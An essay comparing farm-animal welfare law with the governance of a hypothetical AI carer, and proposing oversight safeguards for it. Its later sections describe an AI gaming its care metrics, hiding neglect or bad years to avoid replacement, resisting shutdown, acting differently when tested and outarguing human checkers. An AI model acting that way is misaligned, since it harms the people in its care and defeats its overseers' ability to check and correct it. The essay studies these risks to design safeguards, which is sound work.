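California's voters set welfare standards themselves in 2018, when about 63 percent of them approved Proposition 12. Unlike Proposition 2, the new measure specified minimum space in numbers. It requires 24 square feet (2.23 square metres) for each breeding sow, almost exactly the EU's figure for most groups. It also bans the sale in California of pork, veal and eggs from animals kept in conditions that don't meet its standards, wherever the animals were raised.

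The measure that voters passed still takes its floor space for cage-free hens from an industry document, United Egg Producers' 2017 guidelines. Because the measure names that edition, the trade association can't loosen the legal standard by revising its guidelines. State officials finished the detailed regulations three years after the measure's deadline, and California began to enforce the pork standard only in July 2023. The regulations require farms to be certified by the state or by an approved private certifier. A farm that hires a private certifier pays its own inspector, which is the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues studied in Gujarat.

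The pork industry's first objection is cost. Producers told the courts that compliance would raise the cost of producing a pig by about 9 percent. Hannah Hawkins, Shawn Arita and Seth Meyer of USDA estimated that prices of the affected cuts in California rose by about 20 percent on average in the months after enforcement began. Such an increase is hardest on poorer shoppers. The estimate may overstate the long-term increase, because few farms had converted by then and compliant pork was scarce.

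The other objection is that Californians are making rules for other people's farms. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork, but their state produces almost none of it, so most of the burden of converting falls on farmers in states like Iowa and Minnesota, who have no vote in California. These farmers can sell elsewhere, but processors cut up each pig and send the parts to many states, which makes the Californian share hard to keep separate. Justice Brett Kavanaugh of the US Supreme Court worried that other laws could follow, and that a state might, for example, refuse fruit picked by workers without legal immigration status.

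The Supreme Court nevertheless upheld Proposition 12 in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023). All nine justices rejected the argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it controls business outside the state. They disagreed about whether the law's burden on interstate trade outweighed its local benefits. Four justices in the majority thought the producers had not alleged a substantial burden. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought they had, but she and two others concluded that judges can't weigh a financial cost against a moral benefit. The other four justices would have let the producers continue their case.

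Judges can weigh profit against suffering, as English judges did in Ford v Wiley and Israeli judges did in the foie gras case, but those judges were applying cruelty laws that called for the comparison. The American court was deciding whether judges should strike down a law that voters had passed, and Barrett's position leaves the comparison to the voters.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear another challenge, from Iowa's pork producers. Opponents have since relied more on the federal government. In July 2025 the Justice Department sued California over its egg rules, arguing that the federal egg inspection statute requires uniform national standards and overrides the state's rules. That statute covers the quality and condition of eggs, so the suit depends partly on whether rules about hens' housing count as rules about egg quality or condition.

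Bills in Congress, including the Save Our Bacon Act in the House and the Food Security and Farm Protection Act in the Senate, would stop states from setting conditions on how farmers in other states raise the animals they sell. The industry is divided because some producers have spent heavily on larger pens and would lose the higher prices that cover the expense. Under either bill, Iowa would set the rules for its own sows even when the meat was sold in California, and Iowa's livestock statute accepts any customary practice.

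## The argument from farm animals to an AI carer, and the objections to it

When producers weakened a farm welfare rule, somebody outside the industry could usually respond. A judge in New Zealand ruled against the pig code, Californians voted for larger pens, and campaigners hid cameras in dairies. An AI carer might hold so much power that nobody was left in that position. The argument for worrying about this runs as follows:

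1. A custodian writes its own duties to its wards, checks whether it has met them, and decides what happens if it has not.
2. The custodian's interests sometimes conflict with the wards'.
3. The wards cannot leave, contest the custodian's decisions or retaliate.
4. Where these three conditions hold, the duties gradually come to serve the custodian.
5. An AI carer could meet all three conditions.

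If the premises are true, an AI carer's duties could come to serve the AI, or the company that runs it, even if the AI never broke any of those duties. Similarly, a South Dakota farmer who follows custom doesn't break the cruelty law.

Writers on AI often compare people to animals. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) builds an argument on that remark, and other writers have compared people to zoo animals and ants. None of them discusses farm welfare codes, and the inference from those codes to an AI carer is untested.

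### What the farm record can test

No farming industry fully meets the first condition. Egg producers probably came closest under Arizona's old rules, but the state could still punish them. Farm law therefore shows what happens when keepers do much of the work of writing and checking the standards. It is reasonable to expect worse from a custodian that writes, checks and enforces them all itself, but that is an extrapolation.

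Conflicts of interest are easy to find on farms. Lord Coleridge valued one at forty shillings, and the European Commission, in its leaked draft, valued another at a fraction of a cent per egg.

Farm animals always meet the third condition, so the farm record can't show how much of their treatment results from their inability to complain. That would require comparing them with similar animals that could complain, for example by suing, and there are none.

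The fourth premise has considerable support. Canadian producers postponed their deadline on sow stalls, British pig farmers made routine tail docking normal despite a ban, and American legislatures exempted whatever farmers usually did. Where standards became stricter, as with Europe's ban on bare cages, legislators or voters had usually overruled the industry, so the first condition did not hold. An industry that tightened its own code at real expense, without pressure from buyers, courts or campaigners, would refute the premise. Canada's 2014 pig code may be an example, but the industry postponed its most expensive requirement.

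The farm record can't test the fifth premise at all, because it contains no information about what an AI would want or how much authority people would give it.

### What would an AI gain from neglect?

One objection is that farming exists to make money from animals, while an AI carer might have no such purpose. It would then lack the financial motive that farmers have for making animals grow too fast for their legs, and much of what is worst about farming would not apply to its care of people. However, the second premise requires only some conflicts of interest, and several could remain.

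One possible conflict between an AI and the people in its care is over resources, because land, energy and computing power spent on people cannot go to anything else. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Tegmark (2017) imagines an extreme case, the zookeeper, in which an all-powerful AI keeps some humans as a curiosity, much as people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. The AI provides food, safety and enough variety to keep its humans interesting to watch. This uses almost none of the AI's resources, yet the humans' lives are worse than they could be because, Tegmark argues, people design zoos to make humans happy, not pandas, and the AI likewise designs its zoo for its own purposes.

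The scenario is a story, not evidence, and it is a little unfair to zoos, many of which take welfare seriously. But it describes how neglect could happen without a profit motive. The AI has little to gain from treating people badly or from treating them better.

A carer may also prefer wards who are easy to look after. Farmers dock pigs' tails partly because docking is cheaper than changing the pen. Carers have done comparable things to people. Human Rights Watch reported in 2018 that American nursing homes often gave antipsychotic drugs to residents with dementia, without an appropriate diagnosis, to make them easier to manage. An AI carer might find sedated people easier to look after even if it made no money from sedating them.

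Conflicts over measurement are probably the hardest to notice. Suppose an AI looks after a town, and its standard of care counts injuries. Some residents like to walk by the river at night, and a few of them fall each year. If the AI locks the riverside gate after dark, injuries go down and its record improves, but the lost walks aren't counted. The AI makes no money from this, but if its developers trained it to pursue a good record, or use the record to decide whether to keep it running, it has much the same reason to lock the gate as a farmer has to cut costs.

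The AI may also belong to a company. If the company charges a fixed fee per resident, it makes more profit when care costs less, and an AI that follows the company's instructions will act on that interest.

An AI might even neglect people on principle. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* considers whether some future beings could matter more than humans, for example because they felt far more pleasure and pain. One reason it gives for doubt is that we don't normally think emotional people deserve more consideration than even-tempered ones. But most people readily believe that their interests outrank a pig's. An AI that took a similar view of humans could give them less than they needed and sincerely think it was being fair.

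These conflicts are milder than a farmer's, and an AI carer would probably be less dangerous than a business that profits from its wards' discomfort. Small conflicts can still do great harm when the ward has no say, as the price of a cage-free egg shows. But farmers care about fractions of a cent because their competitors do, and an AI carer with plenty of resources and no rivals could be more generous.

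### An AI that is built to care

Developers might avoid most of these conflicts by building an AI that wants people to do well. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, proposed something like this at a conference in August 2025. According to Rogelberg (2025), Hinton expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, so he thinks trying to dominate it is the wrong approach. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, so he wants companies to give AI "maternal instincts".

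A clever AI might be able to rewrite its own motives, but Hinton thinks most of these AI mothers would keep their maternal instinct because they wouldn't want people to die. A loving mother would likewise refuse a pill that stopped her caring about her child. This reasoning assumes an AI that already cares in the right way, and Hinton has said he doesn't know how to build one technically.

If developers succeeded, parental care would be encouraging evidence. Most parents have great power over their children and use it well without constant inspection. Societies still don't let parents alone define their duties and judge whether they have met them. Teachers and doctors see the children, relatives intervene, and a court can remove a child from a dangerous home. A child also grows up, leaves, and can tell the parents what they got wrong, whereas people in the care of an AI might depend on it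 all their lives.

Pet owners are less reassuring. Breeders have given pugs and French bulldogs such flat faces that many of these dogs struggle to breathe. For a 2012 study, Packer, Hendricks and Burn surveyed dog owners at a British veterinary hospital. More than half of the owners whose dogs showed signs of obstructed airways said their dogs had no breathing problem. Some seem to have thought that noisy breathing was normal for the breed. Those owners were in effect applying a custom test, even though they loved their dogs and made no money from them.

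#### The keeper who loves her hens

Suppose a woman keeps 200 hens as companions and sells nothing. She loves them, and nobody else has a say in how they live. A fox kills three of them, so she shuts the flock indoors, and foxes kill no more of them. She notices that the hens peck each other less in dim light, so she turns down the lamps, and injuries fall too. She keeps careful records of deaths, injuries and weight, and all three improve. Ten years later the hens live in a warm, dim, safe shed and have not scratched in soil since she shut them in.

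She never saved money at the hens' expense, and she had a welfare reason for every change. The changes also spared her from finding dead birds in the morning, and she had no good way to tell how much that influenced her judgement. She may have been right about the fox. But she had designed the hens' lives and was also the only person who could assess them. A neighbour who knew about hens might have suggested a fence.

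This case is a problem for Hinton's proposal because a custodian whose affection removes its motive to exploit a ward may still not know what is good for the ward. The case is also a reason to read the second premise broadly, since a custodian's interests can include its peace of mind and its wish to believe that it is doing a good job.

#### Is kindness enough?

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI's kindness would not be enough, because people would still be at its mercy. In his words, "the pets of kind owners are still pets". He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. For Pettit, a decision stops being arbitrary when the people it affects can effectively contest it. A superintelligent AI might listen to people's objections, but it could still overrule them, so they could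 not effectively contest its decisions.

He adds that people would have a strong incentive to please such an AI, as dogs please their owners to get food. Because they would depend on the AI's goodwill, they would have a reason to say that they were happy, and even a sincere AI could wrongly conclude from its surveys that all was well.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also count against a perfectly good God, who could interfere in people's choices without their control, yet many people would still want such a God to exist. Luck then imagines that humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten it. He thinks an AI that could overrule people and stop the attacks would be better than one that could never act against human interests and so would let them happen. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus,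 who argues that parents can't raise children well without some power to dominate them, though they should have as little of it as possible. Luck concludes that domination by the right kind of agent may be acceptable, but he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be that kind of agent.

Luck's example is about stopping people from harming others, where the case for overruling them is strongest. The keeper of the hens was deciding what was good for the hens themselves, and nobody could easily see when she was wrong. Someone who accepts his view still needs a way to tell the right kind of carer from one that means well but is mistaken.

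Sparrow would object to rule by an AI even if its care were perfect and never got worse, because people would no longer govern themselves.

### People can complain

Unlike hens, people can tell an inspector about their lives. This difference is important, and American nursing homes offer a partial test of how much it protects people. Residents depend on the homes for almost everything, and the homes supply much of the evidence about their own performance.

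The federal government rates nursing homes from one to five stars on a public website. State inspections and payroll records provide some of the data, but the measures of residents' health come largely from the homes, which must record, for example, whether a resident has had a fall that caused a major injury. In 2020 Sanghavi and colleagues compared these records with hospital claims to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. The homes had reported only 58 percent of the major-injury falls that appeared in the claims, according to Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*. A similar study found that homes had reported 55 percent of pressure ulcers, or bedsores.

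Sanghavi and Chen then examined how reporting varied across 13,179 homes between 2011 and 2017. They counted only residents who returned to the same home within a day of leaving hospital, so the staff could easily have learned what had happened. The homes reported 60 percent of the 98,669 serious falls. The table groups the homes by the share they reported.

| | Under 50% | 50 to 80% | Over 80% |
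|---|---|---|---|
| Number of homes | 3,928 | 4,927 | 3,813 |
| Average share of serious falls reported | 33.0% | 68.4% | 94.3% |
| Hospital stays for serious falls, per 100 residents | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Published fall measure (lower looks better) | 2.63 | 3.51 | 3.71 |
| Stars for quality measures | 3.69 | 3.51 | 3.52 |
| Stars for inspections | 2.69 | 2.74 | 2.84 |
| Stars for staffing | 2.98 | 3.08 | 3.21 |

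The homes that reported the fewest falls sent residents to hospital about as often as those that reported the most, but their published fall measure was 29 percent lower. A family comparing homes by that measure would have been misled. These homes also had slightly more stars for quality, which depended largely on their own reports, and slightly fewer for inspections and staffing, which other people could check.

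This doesn't prove that the homes lied. In states where homes reported more of their falls, they tended to report fewer of their pressure ulcers, so a general habit of concealment doesn't explain the pattern well. Some staff may just have filled in the forms badly, and an AI carer would probably keep better records than a tired nurse. The study also measured reporting, not the quality of care, so it gives more support to the worry about custodians who check themselves than to the claim that their duties get worse.

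It is also an imperfect test of complaints, because about 60 percent of residents in these homes had Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia. Many of them would have struggled to describe a fall or notice that the home had left it out of the record.

In Britain, official ratings of care homes can also be a poor guide to how often residents fall. *Falls Among Residents Living in Care Homes Using Real‐Time Data Collection* (2026) found no relationship between how often residents fell and their home's rating. Homes rated "requires improvement" were more likely to leave out how badly a resident had been hurt. The study excluded homes with the worst rating because there were too few, so it can't show whether the ratings identify the most dangerous homes.

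The ability to complain has still done a lot for nursing home residents, who live far better than caged hens. Relatives, lawyers and journalists can act on what residents tell them. But a complaint is much more useful if someone outside the home can check it. Researchers could count the falls missing from nursing homes' reports because hospitals had billed Medicare separately. If one AI ran the home, the hospital and the billing, all the records would come from the same source, and comparing them might reveal very little.

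People might also have less desire to complain about an AI. Tegmark thinks that a superhuman AI with almost any goals could easily trick people into liking it. In his zookeeper scenario, people do know that something is wrong. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them as humans who "lament their fate", but the AI is under no pressure to respond.

### Who revises the standards that people write?

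People would presumably write the first standards for an AI carer, so the AI would not begin with the advantage that farmers have when they help to write a code. But a standard written in advance leaves a lot for someone to interpret. Californian officials had to decide how many square inches a hen needed to turn around, and New Jersey officials counted any practice that agricultural colleges commonly taught as "humane".

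Interpretation becomes more important as the gap in ability grows. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would be hard to instruct sensibly, whether or not it wanted to obey. Ants that could give orders to humans might ask for sugar, but they would have no useful instructions about pesticide licences or where to build a road. Most decisions affecting them would involve things they had never thought about.

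Tegmark's second version of the zookeeper scenario begins with a well-meant instruction. Designers build a friendly AI to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy while it improves itself. The AI confines them to a "happiness factory", where it keeps them healthy and entertains them with virtual reality and recreational drugs, and it uses the rest of the Earth for other purposes. It has arguably met its standard. The designers never said whether a drugged and confined person counts as happy, perhaps because they didn't realize they needed to.

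Better drafting could rule out that result, but probably not every result like it. Tegmark told IEEE Spectrum that he had some misgivings about every future in his book, however positive he tried to make it sound.

People would therefore need to revise the standard as they learned more, and whoever knew most about current care would have the most influence over the revisions. In Canada, the panel that reviews a farm code relies partly on the industry's own assessments. An AI carer could hold nearly all the information about how people were doing.

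Suppose the original standard gives every resident an hour of human company a day. Twenty years later, few people want to visit, and the AI reports that residents are just as content with its company and proposes to count that instead. The AI may be right, but the people deciding would be relying on its measurements, and many residents would have little experience of anything else. This would resemble regulatory capture, though it could happen without anyone intending it.

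People could instead refuse all revisions. California did something similar when it tied its floor space for hens to a single edition of an industry guideline. But a fixed standard can become outdated, as British Columbia's list of dated codes could. Sparrow sees a greater danger in fixing an AI's motives, because its idea of people's interests could then come to differ from their own idea of them.

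It helps that humans would write the first draft of an AI carer's standards, but only as long as they understand the care well enough to revise the standards.

### Is AI more like a trading partner?

Some writers think animals are the wrong comparison. Barnett (2025), in *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, a post on an effective altruism forum, mainly discusses how people should treat AIs. In the discussion that followed, he argued that relations between stronger and weaker groups of humans are a better guide to how people and AIs will get along. Animals can't negotiate, sign contracts or take part in a legal system, whereas people and AIs can talk to each other fluently.

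Barnett accepts that strong groups have often enslaved or colonised weak ones. But large countries also trade with small ones instead of invading them, companies hire low-paid workers instead of enslaving them, and men have largely accepted women's rights. He attributes this restraint mainly to institutions and incentives, such as secure property rights, and less to the moral values of the strong.

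One critic in the discussion doubted that communication makes so much difference, since slaveholders in North America exploited people they could talk to, and adults protect newborn babies, who can't agree to anything. The critic thought people exploit animals because they benefit from it and have the power to. Barnett answered that communication makes peaceful trade possible but doesn't guarantee it.

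Trade protects the weaker side only if that side has something to offer and can refuse a bad deal. According to the theory of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but the weaker party's gains may still be too small to live on. People who owned land or shares could pay for their care, choose between several AI carers and leave a bad one. For them, the third premise would be false and the argument from farm animals would fail. Someone who owned nothing they could trade with an AI, and who lived where one AI provided all the care, would be much closer to the hen's position.

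Barnett's distinction between welfare and rights also supports part of the argument. He says that a welfare approach often treats a being as a passive recipient of care, while a rights approach gives it control over its own life and resources. He thinks adult humans' well-being depends mainly on that control. Barnett uses this to argue for giving AIs legal rights. He doesn't apply it to people in an AI's care, but it seems to fit them at least as well. Farm law follows the welfare approach almost completely. For example, EU law sets a minimum space for a caged hen, but the hen has no way to claim it.

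### The power to retaliate

According to an old view, strong beings have duties of justice only towards those who can resist them. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but so weak in body and mind that they could never make anyone feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not apply to them and they could own no property. He added that humans plainly stood in this relation to animals. Cruelty statutes offer pigs roughly what Hume described, which is gentle treatment without justice.

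On Hume's view, the animal analogy is wrong now but could become right. People can still switch off an AI system, sue the company that runs it or vote for politicians who would ban it, so the company has good reason to keep them satisfied. Sparrow points out that writers on superintelligence generally assume it could defeat human attempts to limit its power. If they are correct, people could end up like Hume's creatures, who can reason and object but are too weak to resist.

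The power to retaliate can't fully explain good treatment, because babies and people with advanced dementia lack it and many still get devoted care. They often have relatives who love them, and courts and public officials who can act on their behalf.

A person with advanced dementia is probably the closest human parallel to an animal on a farm. She can't easily leave, challenge a decision or retaliate, and an AI could run her care home without being superintelligent. The argument is much weaker for a healthy adult with savings, a vote and a choice of carers, who would lose those protections only if people gave them up or AI became far more powerful.

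## Safeguards for people in the care of an AI

Most adults can change doctors, sue a hospital and vote against the politicians who fund it. An AI carer could do much useful work without weakening these protections, as long as people wrote its duties, checked its work and dealt with its failures. The argument from farm animals starts from a custodian that does all three itself, so the obvious safeguard is to prevent the carer from doing any of them.

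Suppose a town of 20,000 people hands its health care to an AI. The AI diagnoses illnesses, decides who gets which treatment and when, directs the nurses and machines, and publishes yearly figures on recoveries, waiting times and deaths. The figures are excellent and may well be true, but the residents can't easily check them because they all come from the AI's own records.

### Writing the standard

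The town begins with a standard that its residents wrote. Under it, for example, a woman who breaks her hip gets physiotherapy until she walks as well as she did before the fall. After a few years, the AI gives everyone six sessions, which is enough for most patients to cross a room with a walking frame. When a patient's daughter complains, the AI truthfully replies that six sessions is its normal practice.

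A South Dakota farmer could defeat a cruelty charge by showing that the practice was customary. This defence deserves even less weight when an AI carer uses it. A new farming method has to spread from farm to farm before it is customary, but an AI that treats everyone in a town can change its practice for all of them overnight, so its custom is just its latest decision. The standard should therefore say that the carer's usual practice is never a defence.

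Ordinary medical law might not go that far. In Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957), an English judge told the jury that a doctor was not negligent if he followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepted as proper. The House of Lords added in Bolitho (1997) that a court may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis. This approach depends on many doctors being free to disagree. If one company's AI did most of the diagnosing, that company would largely determine the usual practice in medicine.

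The residents also need to control revisions to the standards. The AI would often be the best source on what was medically possible, so they should consult it. It could propose changes and publish its evidence, but it would have no vote and could not keep a subject off the agenda. Canadian pig producers can keep subjects off the agenda by declining to open their code for revision.

An ordinary vote could raise the standard, and the AI could exceed it at any time. Residents would have to consent explicitly to any lower standard, which would lapse after perhaps five years unless they renewed it. Canada's farm codes are almost the opposite, since no amendment goes ahead without the industry's support. In New Zealand, pig farmers who wanted to keep the old crate rules until 2035 had to persuade Parliament only once. Under a five-year lapse, they would have to make their case again in 2030, when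 people would know how many farms had converted.

Having a change expire after a trial period is little use if nobody can reverse its effects. If the AI closes the rehabilitation ward and the physiotherapists move away, nobody will be there to keep the old promise when it returns after five years. The town could make the AI keep the ward open during the trial period, although that would sometimes waste money.

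A harder problem is that the residents don't all have the same interests. Perhaps 20 or 30 of them will break a hip in a given year. The rest might vote to cut physiotherapy and spend the savings on shorter waits for everyone, but they would be consenting to a lower standard for somebody else. A veto for hip patients would protect them, but every other group of patients would want one too, and the town might never be able to move money from one treatment to another. A reasonable compromise is a minimum standard for each patient that a majority can't lower, with ordinary votes on anything above it. Someone other than the AI would still have to set that minimum, which is as hard as deciding when an animal's suffering is unnecessary.

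### Checking the care

Farms often pay the people who inspect them, but in the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported more honestly when the plant could not choose or dismiss them. The town could pay for assessors through a tax that the AI doesn't collect, and assign them by lot for fixed terms. Each year the assessors would pick patients at random, ask what happened to them, examine them, and compare the results with the AI's records.

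They wouldn't need to see many. If the AI's records are wrong for 5 percent of patients, and an assessor can spot a wrong record by examining the patient, the chance that a random sample of 200 contains no wrong records is

0.95^200 ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 28,000. If the records are wrong for only 1 percent of patients, the chance of missing the problem rises to 13 percent, and the assessors would need about 300 patients to bring it down to 5 percent. The AI's intelligence makes no difference to these odds unless it can predict or influence who is in the sample, or fool the assessor during the examination.

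Chosen samples and expected visits have both caused problems in farm inspections. Campaigners said that a worker at the Gloucestershire dairy hit a calf less than a minute after the inspector left. An AI that ran the town's appointments and telephones could probably work out who was about to have a visit, so the assessors might have to draw names on paper and turn up at people's homes without ringing first.

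AI models can also behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them, as Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025, so it is risky to judge an AI carer by how it handles invented patients. Checking real patients after their treatment avoids much of this problem. If assessors choose patients at random in December, an AI that treated their hips in March couldn't have known whom the assessors would examine, so it has to treat everyone properly or risk discovery. The AI could still alter the records afterwards, but the assessors can compare them with how well the patients walk.

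Some figures should come from sources the AI doesn't run. A public registrar can count deaths, pharmacies outside the town can report what residents buy, and hospitals elsewhere can report what condition patients arrived in. Researchers discovered how many falls American nursing homes had left out of their reports only because hospitals had billed Medicare separately. If the town also put its AI in charge of the pharmacies and the registry to save money, it would lose this check.

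Even excellent assessors may miss harm that the standard doesn't mention, such as pain or loneliness. They can reduce this risk by asking open questions and by choosing some measures after the year has ended. But a patient who has known only the AI's care may not know what it lacks. The best remedy is probably to compare the town with places that have different carers, which is possible only while such places exist.

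### Enforcing the standard

The worst neglect on farms can be the hardest for British councils to act on, because they have to feed any cattle they seize. The town would face the same difficulty on a larger scale. If its assessors found that the AI was neglecting patients, the town could hardly switch it off immediately, because some patients would be in surgery.

It would therefore need a remedy that works without the AI's cooperation. The AI's contract could end on a fixed date unless the residents renewed it, so nobody would have to prove fault to remove it. An outside body could hold copies of the medical records in a form that other carers could use. The town, not the AI, would control the buildings and the bank account. Each resident could also have a health budget to take to another provider. A patient unhappy with six sessions of physiotherapy could then go elsewhere without having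 to persuade anyone that the AI was wrong.

These remedies depend on residents having another source of care. The town might pay a second provider, with human doctors or a different AI, to look after a tenth of the residents. This would cost more, and some of those patients might get worse care. In return, the town could compare the two providers' results, and the second could take on more patients if the main one failed.

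Leaving also helps some people much more than others. A person with advanced dementia can't look for a new carer, and if the healthier residents leave, those who remain will be least able to complain. English law already provides independent mental capacity advocates for some people who can't make a serious decision about treatment or housing and have no family or friends to consult. An advocate in the town would need a source of information other than the AI and the power to move a patient.

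Making replacement the main threat is also dangerous. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI whose goals differ from people's has a strong incentive to resist shutdown, because it can't pursue its goals afterwards. They add that threatening further punishment is useless against an AI that already expects people to shut it down. A town that threatened to delete its AI carer after one bad year could give it a strong reason to hide bad years. Moving a replaced AI to other work might weaken that reason, but an AI that cared about running the town's health care would still want to avoid being replaced.

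### Is a right to decent care enough?

Instead of building these institutions, the town could give every resident a legal right not to suffer needlessly. Cruelty statutes give animals a version of this right. Salib and Goldstein consider giving AIs a similar right and conclude that it would by itself have "little effect" on the risk of conflict between AIs and people.

In Salib and Goldstein's starting game-theory model, people and AIs each choose whether to attack the other side or leave it alone. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so they fight, even though both would be better off at peace. Salib and Goldstein then give AIs a basic right against the worst treatment, such as needless deletion, but people can still exploit AIs, for instance by making them work all the time. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans', and only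 the relative sizes of the numbers matter.

| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI obeys | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Whatever the AI does, humans do better by exploiting it. When they do, the AI gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. The right prevents a war, but the AI gets half of what it would get if people left it alone.

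Salib and Goldstein also doubt that this outcome would last. Under a basic right, whatever one side gains the other loses, so the stronger side is always tempted to break its promise. They think AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. In a contract, each side gives up something it values less than what it receives, so both have a reason to keep trading. For example, people might give an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer.

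Salib and Goldstein do not apply their argument to people in an AI's care, but its negative half seems to apply there too. If the AI carer takes the humans' place and the residents take the AI's, the carer gives the residents the least that the right requires, and they accept because resistance would be worse. A hen in a lawful cage is in much the same position, except that she could never have resisted.

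People may fare worse than the table suggests. Attacking is worth 1,000 to the weaker side in this model because that side can still do serious damage. If the residents had become so dependent on the AI that resistance was worth only 100 to them, the carer could cut their 1,500 to 101 and they would still do better by obeying. Only an outside body that enforced the right could prevent that cut.

The positive half of the argument has the same limit as Barnett's comparison to trading partners, because trade protects only people who have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to sell for longer than many commentators think, partly because people may remain better than AIs at some valuable activities. That may be true of a nurse or a musician, but it is unlikely to help someone in greater need of care, such as a man who has had a severe stroke.

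Property could help protect a person in an AI's care even if he can't work. If his town gives him a health budget, he has something that a company running an AI carer wants. This protection would fail if the carer had no use for money or controlled the budget itself. A right to sue doesn't require him to have anything to trade, and a relative or advocate could use it for him, but how well it protects him depends on the standard the court applies. North Carolina lets any interested person sue over cruelty to animals, but its exemption for livestock production prevents suits over most farm practices.

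People in an AI's care would probably gain more from owning property and having access to a court than from only a right against needless harm.

### A carer that can outargue its checkers

All of these safeguards rely on people who may be much less capable than the AI. Suppose the AI proposes closing the rehabilitation ward and supports the plan with thousands of pages of analysis. A retired physiotherapist on the residents' panel thinks the plan is wrong but can't say exactly why. The AI answers every question politely, and it argues better than she can. The panel approves the closure but can't tell whether it was persuaded by a good argument or by the AI's skill at debating.

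The AI can also wait for oversight to weaken. Members of the panel retire and die, and their successors may have grown up with the AI and trust it. Sweden closed its separate animal welfare agency, citing efficiency, and people in a town that had enjoyed good health care for thirty years would be very tempted to stop paying assessors who never found a problem.

#### Can other AIs check the carer?

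The town could use AI assessors, which could read every page of the analysis. Some evidence suggests that AI models can help a weaker judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judge had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. But the judges could rely on quotations that the experimenters' software had verified against the story. The town would have no such guarantee if the AI carer kept all the records.

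Results are less encouraging when the gap in ability is large. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used games between language models to estimate how often weaker models could oversee stronger ones. With a gap of 400 Elo points, it estimated that oversight would succeed about 52 percent of the time in a debate, but only about 10 percent of the time when the overseer had to find a flaw that the stronger model had hidden in computer code. In chess, which uses the same rating system, a player with a 400-point advantage should win about ten games in eleven. Finding a hidden flaw is probably the closer parallel to overseeing a carer that wants to conceal neglect.

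An AI assessor may also be biased in favour of the carer, even if nobody designed it to be. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that tended to make the same mistakes as they did. *Preference Leakage* (Li and colleagues, 2025) found that judges favoured models trained on text written by the judge itself or by a closely related model. A vet inspecting a farm could be biased in a similar way if they had trained at the same college as the farm's own vet and considered the methods taught there normal.

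Some apparent favouritism is deserved. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were right. But when a strong model was wrong, it was especially likely to prefer its own answer. Reasoning at length before judging reduced the bias. All of these experiments used models that are now outdated, so the size of the bias may have changed.

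A second assessor helps less if it shares the first one's mistakes. If two assessors each miss 10 percent of the carer's failures, and their mistakes are unrelated, 1 percent of the failures will get past both. If the second assessor misses half of what the first one misses, 5 percent will. Hiring a third assessor from the same family of models might add almost nothing. The town would do better to choose assessors from different developers, and to test them by planting errors in copies of old records and counting how many each one finds.

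#### Checks that don't depend on winning an argument

Some safeguards work without anyone having to refute the AI's arguments. An assessor can measure how far a patient walks without understanding the analysis behind her treatment, and a contract with an end date expires no matter how good the carer's reasons for extending it are. Residents can refuse to lower the standard simply because they aren't convinced. They will sometimes refuse a change that would have done them good, but the harm is limited because the AI can still give better care than the standard requires.

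The AI could still persuade the residents to renew its contract every time. They might be right to renew it, if the independent figures were good and the second provider's patients were doing no better. The danger is that they renew it because they can no longer imagine an alternative. The second provider also reduces this risk, by keeping some doctors in practice and some residents used to other care.

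These safeguards would not restrain an AI that could take over the registry, deceive every assessor and ignore the end of its contract. People would then have to rely on the AI's motives, and so on the developers who shaped them. The safeguards can help most earlier, while people can still take a function back. They also help the town notice when it is handing over too much, for instance when the AI offers to run the death registry for free.

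### Present arrangements among AI companies

No law yet governs an AI carer of the kind imagined here. The closest existing rules apply to the companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and mostly cover disasters such as attacks with biological weapons. They are still useful examples because lawmakers and companies have had to decide who writes the standard, who checks it and what happens after a breach.

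Anthropic wrote its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the precautions it would take as its models became more capable. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that a careful company that stops may simply let less careful ones go ahead. This is a serious argument, and it resembles the claim that strict rules for British pig farmers only move production abroad. But the company that the pledge would have held back was also able to withdraw it.

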